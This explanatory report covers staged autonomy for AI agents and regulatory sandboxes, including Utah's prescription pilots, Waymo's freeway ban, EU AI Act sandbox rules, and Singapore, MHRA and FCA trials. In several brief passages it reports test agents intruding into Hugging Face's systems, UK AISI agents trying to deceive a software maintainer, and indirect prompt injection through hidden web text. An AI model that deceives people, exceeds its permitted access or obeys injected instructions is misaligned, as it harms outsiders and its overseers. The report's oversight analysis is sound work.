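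*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each day's prescriptions afterwards. From then on, a physician reviews a sample once a week. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) counts prescriptions instead of patients, which would make the evidence slightly weaker if some patients received more than one.

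By the rule of three, a first stage with no bad prescriptions would give an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of bad prescriptions, and a second stage with none would give about 0.6%. So when the AI starts to prescribe without prior approval, even a perfect record would be compatible with three bad prescriptions in every 100. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be too high for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, because a wrong renewal could cause serious bleeding. Doctronic's stages are larger, with 250 and 1,000 patients, and would give bounds of 1.2% and 0.3% if both had perfect records. That still seems high for a blood thinner, though Doctronic's AI can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed.

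Nolla Health's record probably includes some disagreements between clinicians and the AI. The company reports that clinicians agree with just over 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations. At that rate, clinicians would disagree about four times in 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreements would be less than 2%. Four disagreements in 100 give an upper bound of about 9% on the disagreement rate.

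Most disagreements may be harmless, such as those over which of two reasonable creams to use. Reviewers should therefore count disagreements and harmful errors separately, and set a pass mark for each. Doctronic already grades its disagreements by medical risk. After about three months of use, it had reported none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

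A stage that ends after a set number of patients can also end too soon. A popular app could sign up 100 patients in a few days, but facial irritation may take weeks to appear, and the physician reviewing the prescription won't see it. A minimum period for each stage, with a follow-up message to every patient, would help. Stages can also last longer than expected. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after five months.

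Oversight becomes much weaker once reviewers check only a sample. In its last stage, Doctronic plans to review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets five wrong, a 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the errors, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance. The refund shop can improve on a random sample by checking every refund above £30 and every customer with more than one refund that month, then sampling the rest.

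### Fixing the conditions for demotion

Staff who depend on an agent will find reasons to keep it running, so they should agree on what will trigger a reduction in its autonomy before they depend on it. Staff can apply some triggers without statistics. If the refund agent tries to get around a limit, it returns to the sandbox at once. If the provider changes the model, the agent goes back to working alongside staff. If nobody is available to check yesterday's payments, it stops issuing refunds until somebody is.

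A single ordinary error proves little, so the shop needs a threshold for demoting the agent. An agent that handles 200 refunds a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes about 1.4 errors a week. If the threshold is five errors in a week, that agent would reach it by chance in only about 1.4% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 0.5%, the agent would average seven errors a week and have an 83% chance of reaching the threshold in any given week. With a threshold of three, the shop could react sooner, but it would demote the agent in about one week out of six even at the 0.1% error rate.

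#### Waymo's freeway ban

A regulator can withdraw a system's permission to operate in one setting without restricting it elsewhere. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

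According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV changed Waymo's permit rather than withdrawing it. This limited the decision's downsides and probably made it easier to make quickly. An authority that can only choose between full approval and a total ban may hesitate to act on six days of evidence.

But the fault was in how the cars handled construction zones, which city streets also have. The ban keeps the cars off the roads where a high-speed mistake could be worst, but the fault remains until Waymo repairs it. The shop would face the same problem if its agent paid twice after time-outs. A £20 limit on the agent's refunds would reduce the losses, but the shop could address the cause by barring the agent from any payment that has timed out.

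*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's expansion process already included closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. It also reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. A demotion rule should therefore treat a repeat of a supposedly fixed fault as more serious than its first appearance, since the repeat is also evidence that the organisation can't yet fix it. Waymo stresses that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

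Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too, although California's order didn't apply there. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. Pausing them all is the right response if the same software drives the cars everywhere. Similarly, a company that uses one agent in several departments should demote it in all of them until it knows whether the cause of the problem was local.

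A demoted agent should also have a way to regain its autonomy. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the freeway restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems. But the restriction covers the company's driverless testing permit as well as its commercial one (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)), so Waymo can't use driverless runs on those freeways to show that it has fixed the problems. It will need other evidence, perhaps from a closed course. The shop can bring its agent back the way OpenAI brought back its long-running model, after tests built from the observed failures. It should restart the agent at 25 refunds a day, even if the agent had reached 200.

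A fault confined to one part of an agent's work may justify demoting the agent in that part alone. Utah's listed changes to the Doctronic pilot include removing one drug from the AI's approved list. This kind of demotion causes so little disruption that it can be made when a drug is only suspected of being a problem.

### The dispute over gradual release

Each of these steps exposes someone to an agent that may still have unknown faults. OpenAI defends this by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It says a developer should combine testing with limited, monitored release, pause when problems emerge, and use what it learns to improve the tests before more people get access. Its main evidence is the long-running model that it had to pause.

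In early 2025, OpenAI had made a broader case for the approach, which it calls iterative deployment. Nolan (2025) reported objections to it in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, argued that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully mitigated it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, saw the approach as an excuse to release systems without first sandboxing them properly.

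Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a narrower objection about the burden of proof. He had taken part in the staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, and defended that release as both cautious and incremental. He read OpenAI's post as implying that a company should keep releasing products unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The promotion steps reverse this burden, since the agent keeps its current level of freedom until its record justifies more.

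Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be so similar. The rule of three supports his argument, because after a small change most of the old record is still relevant and the company starts with some evidence. After a large change, n, the number of relevant runs, is close to zero, so the first users of the new system are in effect taking part in a trial.

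OpenAI is right that real use reveals failures that tests miss. Real use is also the only way to establish a very low failure rate, because that takes a huge number of tasks and nobody can write 300,000 different made-up requests. But at a million tasks a day, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 means ten failures a day. Customers lose little if each failure is a £15 refund that the shop can correct, but if each is an injury, the developer has learned the failure rate by injuring people, and later improvements can't undo the harm.

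The 2026 case is also easier to defend than release to the public, because OpenAI gave the model only to its own staff and watched it. But the model's contest entry still affected outsiders who hadn't agreed to it. Unlike patients in Utah's acne pilot, who sign up for it, anyone working in the closure on Route 101 had no choice. Before each increase in the cap, the organisation should write down which outsiders the agent could harm, whether they know about it, and who would compensate them.

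## How regulatory sandboxes for AI work

A shop can decide for itself when its agent may pay refunds, but a company whose agent prescribes medicine or screens job applicants must follow laws that restrict who may do that work or how. The company can test its agent in a regulatory sandbox, under an agreement with the regulator. Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, though its definition doesn't require a regulator to take part. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most schemes by requiring every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox.

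### A hiring agent in the EU procedure

Suppose a company has built an agent that reads job applications and shortlists candidates. The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, so the company will have to meet duties on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. It doesn't know how to meet some of them. For example, the Act expects "representative" training data, but nobody has settled what that means for applicants to a hospital in Lyon.

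The European Commission adopted detailed rules for the procedure on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) reproduces the preamble to these rules. The steps below also draw on an earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), so applicants should check the steps against the final articles.

Under the draft, the company is eligible if its agent isn't yet on the market or is about to change substantially. It applies by form, and the authority considers why the company needs the sandbox, what other firms could learn, the public benefit, how mature the project is and how new the technology is. The authority may also turn down good projects if it has too few staff, and a rejected company can appeal. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* gives the authority three months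 to decide.

The online shop could apply too, but its refund agent raises few questions under the AI Act, so it would probably lose out to the hiring agent.

The company and the authority then agree a sandbox plan. The draft requires the plan to state an end date, the project's aims, the laws it will examine and whether it involves personal data. The plan must also include safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents where the risks justify them. The draft does not require a pass mark, limits on the agent's tools or technical isolation. A company testing a high-autonomy agent should add all three. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which draws on a workshop of academics, officials and practitioners, similarly recommends that providers of agents test operational boundaries, set thresholds for calling in a person and build in points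 where someone can intervene in time.

During the test, the authority gives guidance and keeps records. It can suspend the project if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. The draft also allows suspension if the company breaks the plan. The work may involve a simulated system, real applicants, or meetings about documents. The final rules encourage but don't require authorities to offer testing infrastructure, so the company may have to build the technical sandbox itself.

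At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what happened and what others can learn from it. The draft gives the authority two months to deliver the report. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

After leaving the sandbox, the company is again subject to the ordinary rules. According to the preamble of the final rules, its exit does not authorize it to sell the agent or create a presumption that the agent complies with the law. The company must still complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. For hiring software, the company does this check itself, so the sandbox authority may be the only outsider that examines the agent before launch.

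### What the company and the regulator gain

The company gets answers before it spends its budget on the wrong design. Small firms take part for free, apart from exceptional costs. Authorities that later inspect the agent must take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment within reason.

In a sandbox, the regulator sees how a product works while its developer can still change it, and finds out which rules are unclear. CybeRights cites a national pilot that brought together telecommunications, data protection and innovation authorities. The pilot's main value was to show where their rules overlap or conflict, which a single inspection of a finished product would rarely reveal.

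The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a study of financial sandboxes in which the World Bank found benefits but warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them. Companies also worry about trade secrets, liability and slow reviews, according to the Datasphere Initiative, and often struggle to move products from a sandbox into real use.

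An exit report is also weak evidence of reliability. One of CybeRights' contributors objects to calling sandboxes laboratories, because they typically have no hypothesis and no method that would make their results reproducible. If the hiring company wants to know how often its agent rejects a qualified applicant, it has to design a test for this itself and write it into the plan.

### Fines and damages

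A company in a sandbox must still meet its legal duties, but the sandbox limits the consequences if it fails to. Under the current text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities cannot impose administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act if the company keeps to the sandbox plan and its terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Outside a sandbox, authorities can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the high-risk duties.

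For any other law, the protection applies only if the authority responsible for it actively supervised the project and gave guidance on compliance. A data protection authority that took no part can still fine the hiring company for misusing applicants' records. The plan should therefore name each participating authority and the laws it covers.

Despite this protection, the company is still liable for compensation under existing law if the agent harms a third party during the test. An applicant whom the agent unlawfully rejected because of her age could sue, even if the company had followed the plan in full.

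This is a sensible division. A fine punishes a company for getting an uncertain rule wrong, and the sandbox exists to resolve the uncertainty. Compensation goes to someone who was harmed and had no part in the agreement. But a right to compensation only helps people who know that an agent affected them and can prove it, and only if the company has enough money or insurance to pay.

### Personal data

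The hiring company would like to test its agent on old applications. Article 59 lets a sandbox participant reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, and public services. Neither a private hiring tool nor a refund agent obviously fits, so both companies need another legal basis or made-up data.

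A project that qualifies, such as an agent that schedules cancer screening, has to meet strict conditions. The developer must show that anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't be enough, keep logs, and delete the personal data afterwards. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people in the records. The law also makes permission conditional on a form of technical isolation, because the developer must hold the data in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter.

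CybeRights' contributors fear that Article 59 could become a loophole. They want authorities to record why each project needed real data, which alternatives the developer tried and why those failed.

A different provision may help the hiring company check for discrimination. To find out whether the agent rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models, with the same safeguards.

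### Real-world tests outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. Article 60 originally covered the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, credit and education. The amended version adds AI in products under some EU safety laws, including those for medical devices and toys (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*). A new article lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests for cars, aircraft and other products with their own approval systems, but the state must first adopt a framework for the tests (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems*).

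Under Article 60, the company sends a testing plan to the national authority and registers the test. Unless national law requires express permission, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. This keeps a slow authority from blocking a trial, but a plan may be approved without anyone reading it, so an assessor should ask to see the authority's reply.

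The test can last six months, with one possible extension of another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. That last condition can be hard to meet. If the agent drops an applicant from a shortlist and the employer hires somebody else, restoring the applicant's name a month later achieves nothing. The company would do better to run the agent alongside human recruiters, without letting it affect who gets an interview, until the agent has a track record the company can rely on.

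Article 61 sets the rules for consent. Before the test, the company must tell each participant the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and whom to contact. Participants can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason and without any disadvantage. The company must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy.

A job applicant may agree to a test only because refusing looks uncooperative. For consent to be free, the employer needs to offer an equally good route to applicants who decline, and it shouldn't tell the interviewer who declined. The Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), exempts law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

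Article 61's consent rule refers to tests under Article 60. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on the safeguards for real-world testing, so an assessor should check that the plan covers consent. Consent also protects only people whom the testers expect to involve. UK AISI's agents tried to deceive a software maintainer, and nobody could have asked for his consent beforehand because no one had planned for the agents to contact anyone.

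### Deadlines after the Digital Omnibus

Each member state must have a national sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was a year earlier, and some official pages still list it, including *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. A state can also meet the duty by joining another country's sandbox, if its own companies get equivalent access.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, companies have little need for a sandbox's protection from fines under those duties, and the main reason to apply is the guidance.

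If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to decide on an application, a company that applies on opening day learns the result on 2 November 2027, a month before the duties apply. A company in a slow state would be unwise to plan its launch around a sandbox place.

The Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox. This sandbox would mainly be for systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. OpenAI could apply there with an agent built on its own model. The hiring company rents its model, so it would normally apply to a national authority.

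### Schemes that relax the rules

A 2024 Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to change the rules for an individual company by signing a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with it. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, and state when the company must compensate users. Applicants must show that they have the skills and money to test responsibly, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that they have a plan to monitor those risks.

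Doctronic's agreement, for example, lets its AI make a decision that a licensed clinician would normally make. An EU authority couldn't relax the AI Act's duties in this way, although Article 57 requires it to support innovation with whatever discretion the law gives it.

Utah's approach produces more direct evidence about a rule, because the state can observe what happens without it. But it also exposes patients to the harms the rule was meant to prevent, so the terms of each agreement, such as Legion's pass marks, matter more than in the EU. Utah can't waive federal law, so a company with a state agreement still answers to federal regulators.

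A federal version would remove part of that limit. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let a company ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to arrange a two-year waiver or modification of federal rules, renewable up to a total of ten years. A ten-year waiver is hard to describe as a test, because by then competitors, customers and the company itself will have adapted to the relaxed rule, and restoring the old one would be disruptive whatever the results.

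In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would let companies try AI products under supervision while particular regulations were modified or suspended. It asked for evidence on how to design the Lab, including whether one central body should run it or each regulator should run its own. A bill or a consultation gives a company no protection, so anyone planning a trial under such a scheme should first confirm that it has legal force.

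EU governments are also becoming more open to exemptions, at least outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026 they agreed a non-binding recommendation, proposed by the Commission in September, that sets common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. These sandboxes may give a company temporary relief from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026)). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation doesn't alter Article 57, so the hiring company's duties stay the same.

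### Why a trial may need both kinds of sandbox

The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of each kind of sandbox. If a regulator had approved OpenAI's test plan beforehand, that approval would not have fixed the flaws in the package store. Under rules like the EU's, OpenAI would also have remained liable for any damage to Hugging Face.

The agents' intrusion into another company's systems began in a test that OpenAI had tried to isolate, but that did not make the intrusion lawful or exempt OpenAI from the law. Days after the attack came to light, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU could demand access to frontier models from 2 August 2026. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing incidents at AI labs as the rules' first enforcement test.

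A company can break the law even when its sandbox fully contains the agent. If the hiring company collected its training data unlawfully, running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't make the collection lawful. CybeRights uses a similar example to argue that entering a regulatory sandbox shouldn't shield a company either.

Many trials need only technical isolation. The AI Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market unless it takes place in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

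| Trial | Technical isolation | Legal permission |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent handles made-up requests | Needed | None under the AI Act |
| The hiring agent ranks copies of old applications | Needed | A lawful basis for using the personal data |
| The hiring agent ranks live applicants | Needed for everything except the recruiter's own system | An EU sandbox plan or an approved Article 60 test |

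In the last case, the authority's supervision can't replace any of the isolation, because an official who reads a weekly report can't stop an agent at two in the morning. The plan should state who can halt the agent, and the company should demonstrate the halt to the authority before any applicant takes part.

### Weaker protection

Critics object that regulatory sandboxes expose people to products the ordinary rules would have kept from them. The EU replies that duties and liability still apply and that the authority can stop the test. This is a fair answer for a scheme that mostly offers guidance, but a weaker one for Utah's scheme or the SANDBOX Act, which are meant to remove rules.

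People may also cite a successful test as a reason to abolish the rule for everyone. The companies in a sandbox applied, were selected and worked under close supervision, so their record is little evidence of how careless companies would behave without supervision. CybeRights recommends using sandbox evidence to improve guidance, not to justify weaker safeguards automatically. It also recommends that authorities publish failures. Otherwise, lawmakers would mainly see successful projects.

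According to the OECD, Korea's experience is that excessive safeguard requirements can deter small companies from taking part. The OECD recommends matching safeguards to the risk, which for agents means considering their autonomy and reach. For example, an agent that issues refunds with a £500 daily limit doesn't need the same conditions as one that renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

### Favoured firms

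A company that gets a place in a sandbox receives free advice, a say in how the authority interprets an unclear rule, and a report that speeds up its assessment. Competitors without a place get none of this, and the authority may have rejected them only because it was short of staff.

The EU makes selection fairer through published criteria, a right of appeal and priority for small companies. Larger companies can be charged the actual cost. Competitors also need to learn what the authority decided, but the full exit report is published only if both the company and the authority agree. The draft lets the authority release non-confidential key findings without the company's consent, and the authority should do so whenever it has interpreted an unclear duty.

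Companies can also choose the authority. The OECD warns of "jurisdiction hopping", in which firms look for the most permissive country. The AI Act may encourage this because taking part in one state's sandbox has the same legal effect across the EU. A company could go through an undemanding sandbox and show the report to a stricter authority elsewhere. The final rules are meant to prevent this with common criteria and templates that authorities may adjust only where strictly necessary. But an inexperienced official could still use the template without asking difficult questions, so an assessor should check which tests the report describes, not only whether the company has a report.

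### Regulators too close to the companies they supervise

An authority that has spent a year helping a company may find it hard to conclude that the project failed, because the authority helped write the plan and the failure could look like its own. It may also depend on the company to explain the technology. Even the EU's central team for evaluating models had only 36 staff in July 2026, and national authorities have to supervise sandboxes alongside their other work.

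The main safeguard is that the exit report doesn't determine whether the agent is lawful. Other authorities can still inspect the agent, though they must start from a positive view of the report. The sandbox authority must publish annual reports that include incidents, and the Commission's rules allow, but don't require, an independent body to evaluate the sandboxes.

CybeRights suggests giving officials enough time, expertise and independence to investigate a project, and having colleagues review their conclusions to limit individual bias. For a high-autonomy trial, the authority could also have people who had no part in the plan check the pass mark. They would need the agent's logs as well as the company's summary, since the summary is what a friendly supervisor is most likely to accept.

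## What regulatory sandboxes have achieved

Several regulatory sandboxes for AI published results in 2026. The sandboxes exposed faults in products before launch and showed regulators which rules were unclear. The results provide almost no evidence about whether the products later harmed anyone.

The programmes also differ in kind. Of the 90 AI sandboxes in the Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026), 46 are regulatory, 15 are operational (mainly offering technical testing or infrastructure) and 13 are hybrids. The published breakdown leaves out the other 16. These figures do not show how many products the programmes have tested or how well they tested them.

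### Computer-using agents in Singapore

In August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies began a trial of agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* promised agencies early access to Project Mariner, Google's tool for this. The trial lasted about four months and covered three uses.

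In the first test, an agent checked government websites for faults. It found the ones testers had planted, including dead pages and filler text, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026). The agency doesn't report how many faults the testers planted, or how often the agent flagged pages that had none.

In the second, agents tested the safety of chatbots by entering prompts in several languages and formats. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* (2026) reports close to full accuracy in entering the prompts, which is easier than judging the chatbot's answers. Early on, the model's own content filters blocked some of the test prompts and interrupted the work. Testers who need to switch such filters off should do so only for that test, in a sandbox with no route to outsiders, because UK AISI's agents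 caused trouble when their filters were off and they had internet access.

In the third, an agent guided people through applications for social assistance and asked about missing or inconsistent details, such as incomplete financial information.

The most prominent security risk was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Testers tried this with web content such as advertisements, where the hidden text could lead an agent to treat a malicious action as necessary to its task. Even without an attacker, the social assistance agent occasionally treated ordinary text on a page as an instruction and went to another, potentially malicious, website. A filter for hostile instructions might miss this error because the page contains none, but a list of permitted sites would block the visit.

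The testers also gave this agent personal details that the application didn't need. In a significant number of cases it entered some of them anyway, and it only occasionally asked first. Its screenshots could also capture other details, such as identification numbers on the screen. A refund agent that can see a customer's whole history might likewise include too much of it in a message to a courier.

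The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends matching oversight to risk. Higher-risk actions may need approval in advance, while people can review lower-risk actions afterwards if the outcome is reversible and anyone affected can get redress. By that rule, a person can read the website agent's findings the next day, since checking a page changes nothing. An application sends personal data that nobody can take back, so the applicant should see the completed form before the agent submits it. The redress condition is a useful addition to the sorting questions for the refund agent, because the shop can easily reverse a wrong refusal only if the customer has someone to complain to.

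Google supplied the technology and helped write the report, so the failures it admits are more convincing than the successes. Neither published account gives exact error rates, so another organisation can't use the results to set a pass mark. It can still copy the tests, particularly those involving unneeded personal details, which take almost no effort to add to a trial.

### An AI scribe in tests and in clinics

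The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 51 developers applied and the phase covered seven products. Four were discussed only in expert workshops. The makers of the other three also tested them for about five months, first on controlled data and then in their intended setting, without affecting anyone's care.

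One of the three was TORTUS, which listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its maker has certified it as a low-risk device that only helps with documentation. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it may influence treatment, which is a function of higher-risk devices. The firm calls this "scope drift" and measured how often it happened.

In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the firm describes testing two safeguards by switching each on and off. A checker compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript doesn't support. A separate filter screens the notes clinicians type in and blocks instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The controlled test used 492 consultations, largely simulated, with prompts written to provoke drift. The firm then ran the same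 safeguards in the background on real consultations.

| Result | Controlled test | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Drift without the checker | 2.2% of text chunks | 2.9% |
| Drift with the checker | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Unsupported text left by the checker | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The checker removed about 86% of the drift in the controlled test but only 55% in real consultations, where the remaining drift was more than four times as common. The MHRA describes the checker as consistently effective in both settings, but a hospital that had seen only the controlled results would have expected much less drift in its notes.

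The filter significantly reduced drift in the controlled test but had no significant effect in real consultations. Real clinicians rarely tried to manipulate the product, so the filter had little to block. It may still be useful, but its success in the controlled test was weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary use. The regulator's expert committee warned that developers may prepare for attacks that rarely happen and miss the variety of normal work. The refund shop avoids this by testing ordinary requests as well as hostile ones.

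The unit of measurement also changes how serious the problem looks. The MHRA reports possible drift in about 39% of real notes without safeguards and 20% with them. These figures are compatible with the much lower ones in the table, because each note contains many chunks. If drift affected chunks independently, a note of 17 chunks would give

1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁷ ≈ 39%

1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁷ ≈ 20%

A clinician signs the whole note, so the error rate per note matters most to a hospital. An agent's errors should likewise be measured per run. If each step has a 1.3% chance of error and errors are independent, about 20% of 17-step runs will contain at least one.

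The firm did all the testing and analysis itself, with advice from the regulator. The firm has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, though it published the finding that its filter made little difference.

#### Review that fades

Workshop participants expected clinicians to check notes less carefully as the product proved reliable, the same decline Anthropic measured in people who approve an agent's commands. The MHRA therefore advises developers not to treat human review as a fixed safeguard. Developers could monitor how long reviewers spend on a note and how much they edit it. These are only indirect signs of attention, since a reviewer may spend two minutes on a note while answering the phone. Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors would measure attention better.

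Experts in the programme also disagreed about how accurate a scribe has to be. Some wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes. Participants proposed combining the frequency of errors with their severity, though clinicians said they could often judge severity only afterwards.

#### Changing a product after approval

Two other cases dealt with changes after approval. One involved NHS England's tool for summarising patients' discharge records. Under the plan NHS England developed in the Airlock, staff can't make a planned change until the tool passes checks such as those for invented content and completeness. Staff monitor the same measures in daily use, and a decline can also block a change. The refund shop could similarly make promotion to a higher daily limit depend on the agent's current error rate as well as its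 trial result.

DeepX Health, which makes a tool that sorts skin lesions by cancer risk, explored whether it could phase out clinicians' confirmation of the tool's outputs under a plan agreed in advance. The MHRA notes that removing this confirmation may change a device's risks, and even its legal class, although the model stays the same. Anyone who gives an agent more autonomy should likewise treat the increase as a change to the product and reassess the agent.

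### Germany's rehearsal

Germany's pilot sandbox produced lessons about procedure but no test results. In May 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry began a seven-month simulation of the EU sandbox procedure. Two medical device companies took part for about five months. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* reports that no technical testing took place because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use.

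The companies received reports with recommendations and a roadmap. They also got access to specialists from several authorities, which mattered because their main difficulty was the overlap between the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law. The authorities learned that companies often expect legal advice, but a sandbox can only offer guidance on what regulators will expect.

They also concluded that a suitable company has a legal question that a lawyer can't settle and that matters to other firms. Its product should be developed enough to test but still open to change, and the authority should confirm that test data exists before accepting the project. Strictly requiring test data would have excluded both companies in the rehearsal. To accommodate such projects, the Bundesnetzagentur suggests separate phases, with an early one for legal and theoretical questions.

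The report concludes that sandboxes are effective if authorities choose cases carefully and run the process as structured learning rather than general advice. The rehearsal had only two volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't establish that. It does show that an authority can spend five months on a product without learning how well it works, so an assessor who receives an exit report should ask whether anyone ran the system.

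### Financial firms without live systems

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a Supercharged Sandbox that supplies computing power, software and data to firms still experimenting with AI. The first cohort ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* gives the cohort's size as 22 firms, from 132 applicants, although an FCA list of accepted firms has 23 names.

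NayaOne's *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026) reports that firms in the sandbox used realistic, non-sensitive data and had no contact with live systems. They tested agents on unusual cases and worked on explaining and tracing decisions. Several redesigned their systems, narrowed what the systems would do, or made their agents less risky.

These changes are the programme's best result, because a firm can drop a bad design cheaply before customers depend on it. But NayaOne supplies the platform, and it doesn't name the firms that changed course or report error rates before and after the changes. It credits the programme with proving "operational readiness", but without live systems the firms could show only that an agent was ready for the next test, not whether it would cope with a real bank's delays, outages and customers.

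A second cohort followed in July 2026. CeFPro Connect reports 199 applications for 21 places. Some of the firms are working on safer payments by agents, according to Open Banking Expo, and Anthropic is giving participants access to its Claude models. The FCA still describes the programme as for firms in the "discovery and experiment phase" and runs a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for systems closer to use.

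### How much autonomy the programmes allowed

None of the published accounts includes autonomy ratings, so the last column is inferred from what each product did.

| Programme | Contact with real systems or people | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Google | Government websites and application processes, under safeguards | Moderate to high in website and chatbot tests, lower in applications, where the agent asked people for missing details |
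| AI Airlock phase 2 | Real clinical data for some products, with no effect on care | Low for TORTUS, whose users must review each note |
| Germany's rehearsal | None | None, because no system ran |
| Supercharged Sandbox, first cohort | None | Potentially high for agents, but only inside the test environment |

The Singapore trial is the most relevant to an organisation that wants to give agents more autonomy, because its agents worked through tasks on screen and encountered hostile content. But the tasks, such as checking a website or completing a form, were short. None of the accounts describes an agent that worked unsupervised for days, so their results can't show whether the refund agent could run alone for a week.

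The programmes that kept products furthest from the public also produced the least evidence about real use, though that distance was reasonable for firms that were still experimenting. The Airlock was a better compromise because it ran a product on real consultations but kept the output away from patients, much as the shop's agent had a stage alongside staff. This exposed the gap in the checker's performance without putting anyone's treatment at risk.

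### Funding for earlier fintech firms

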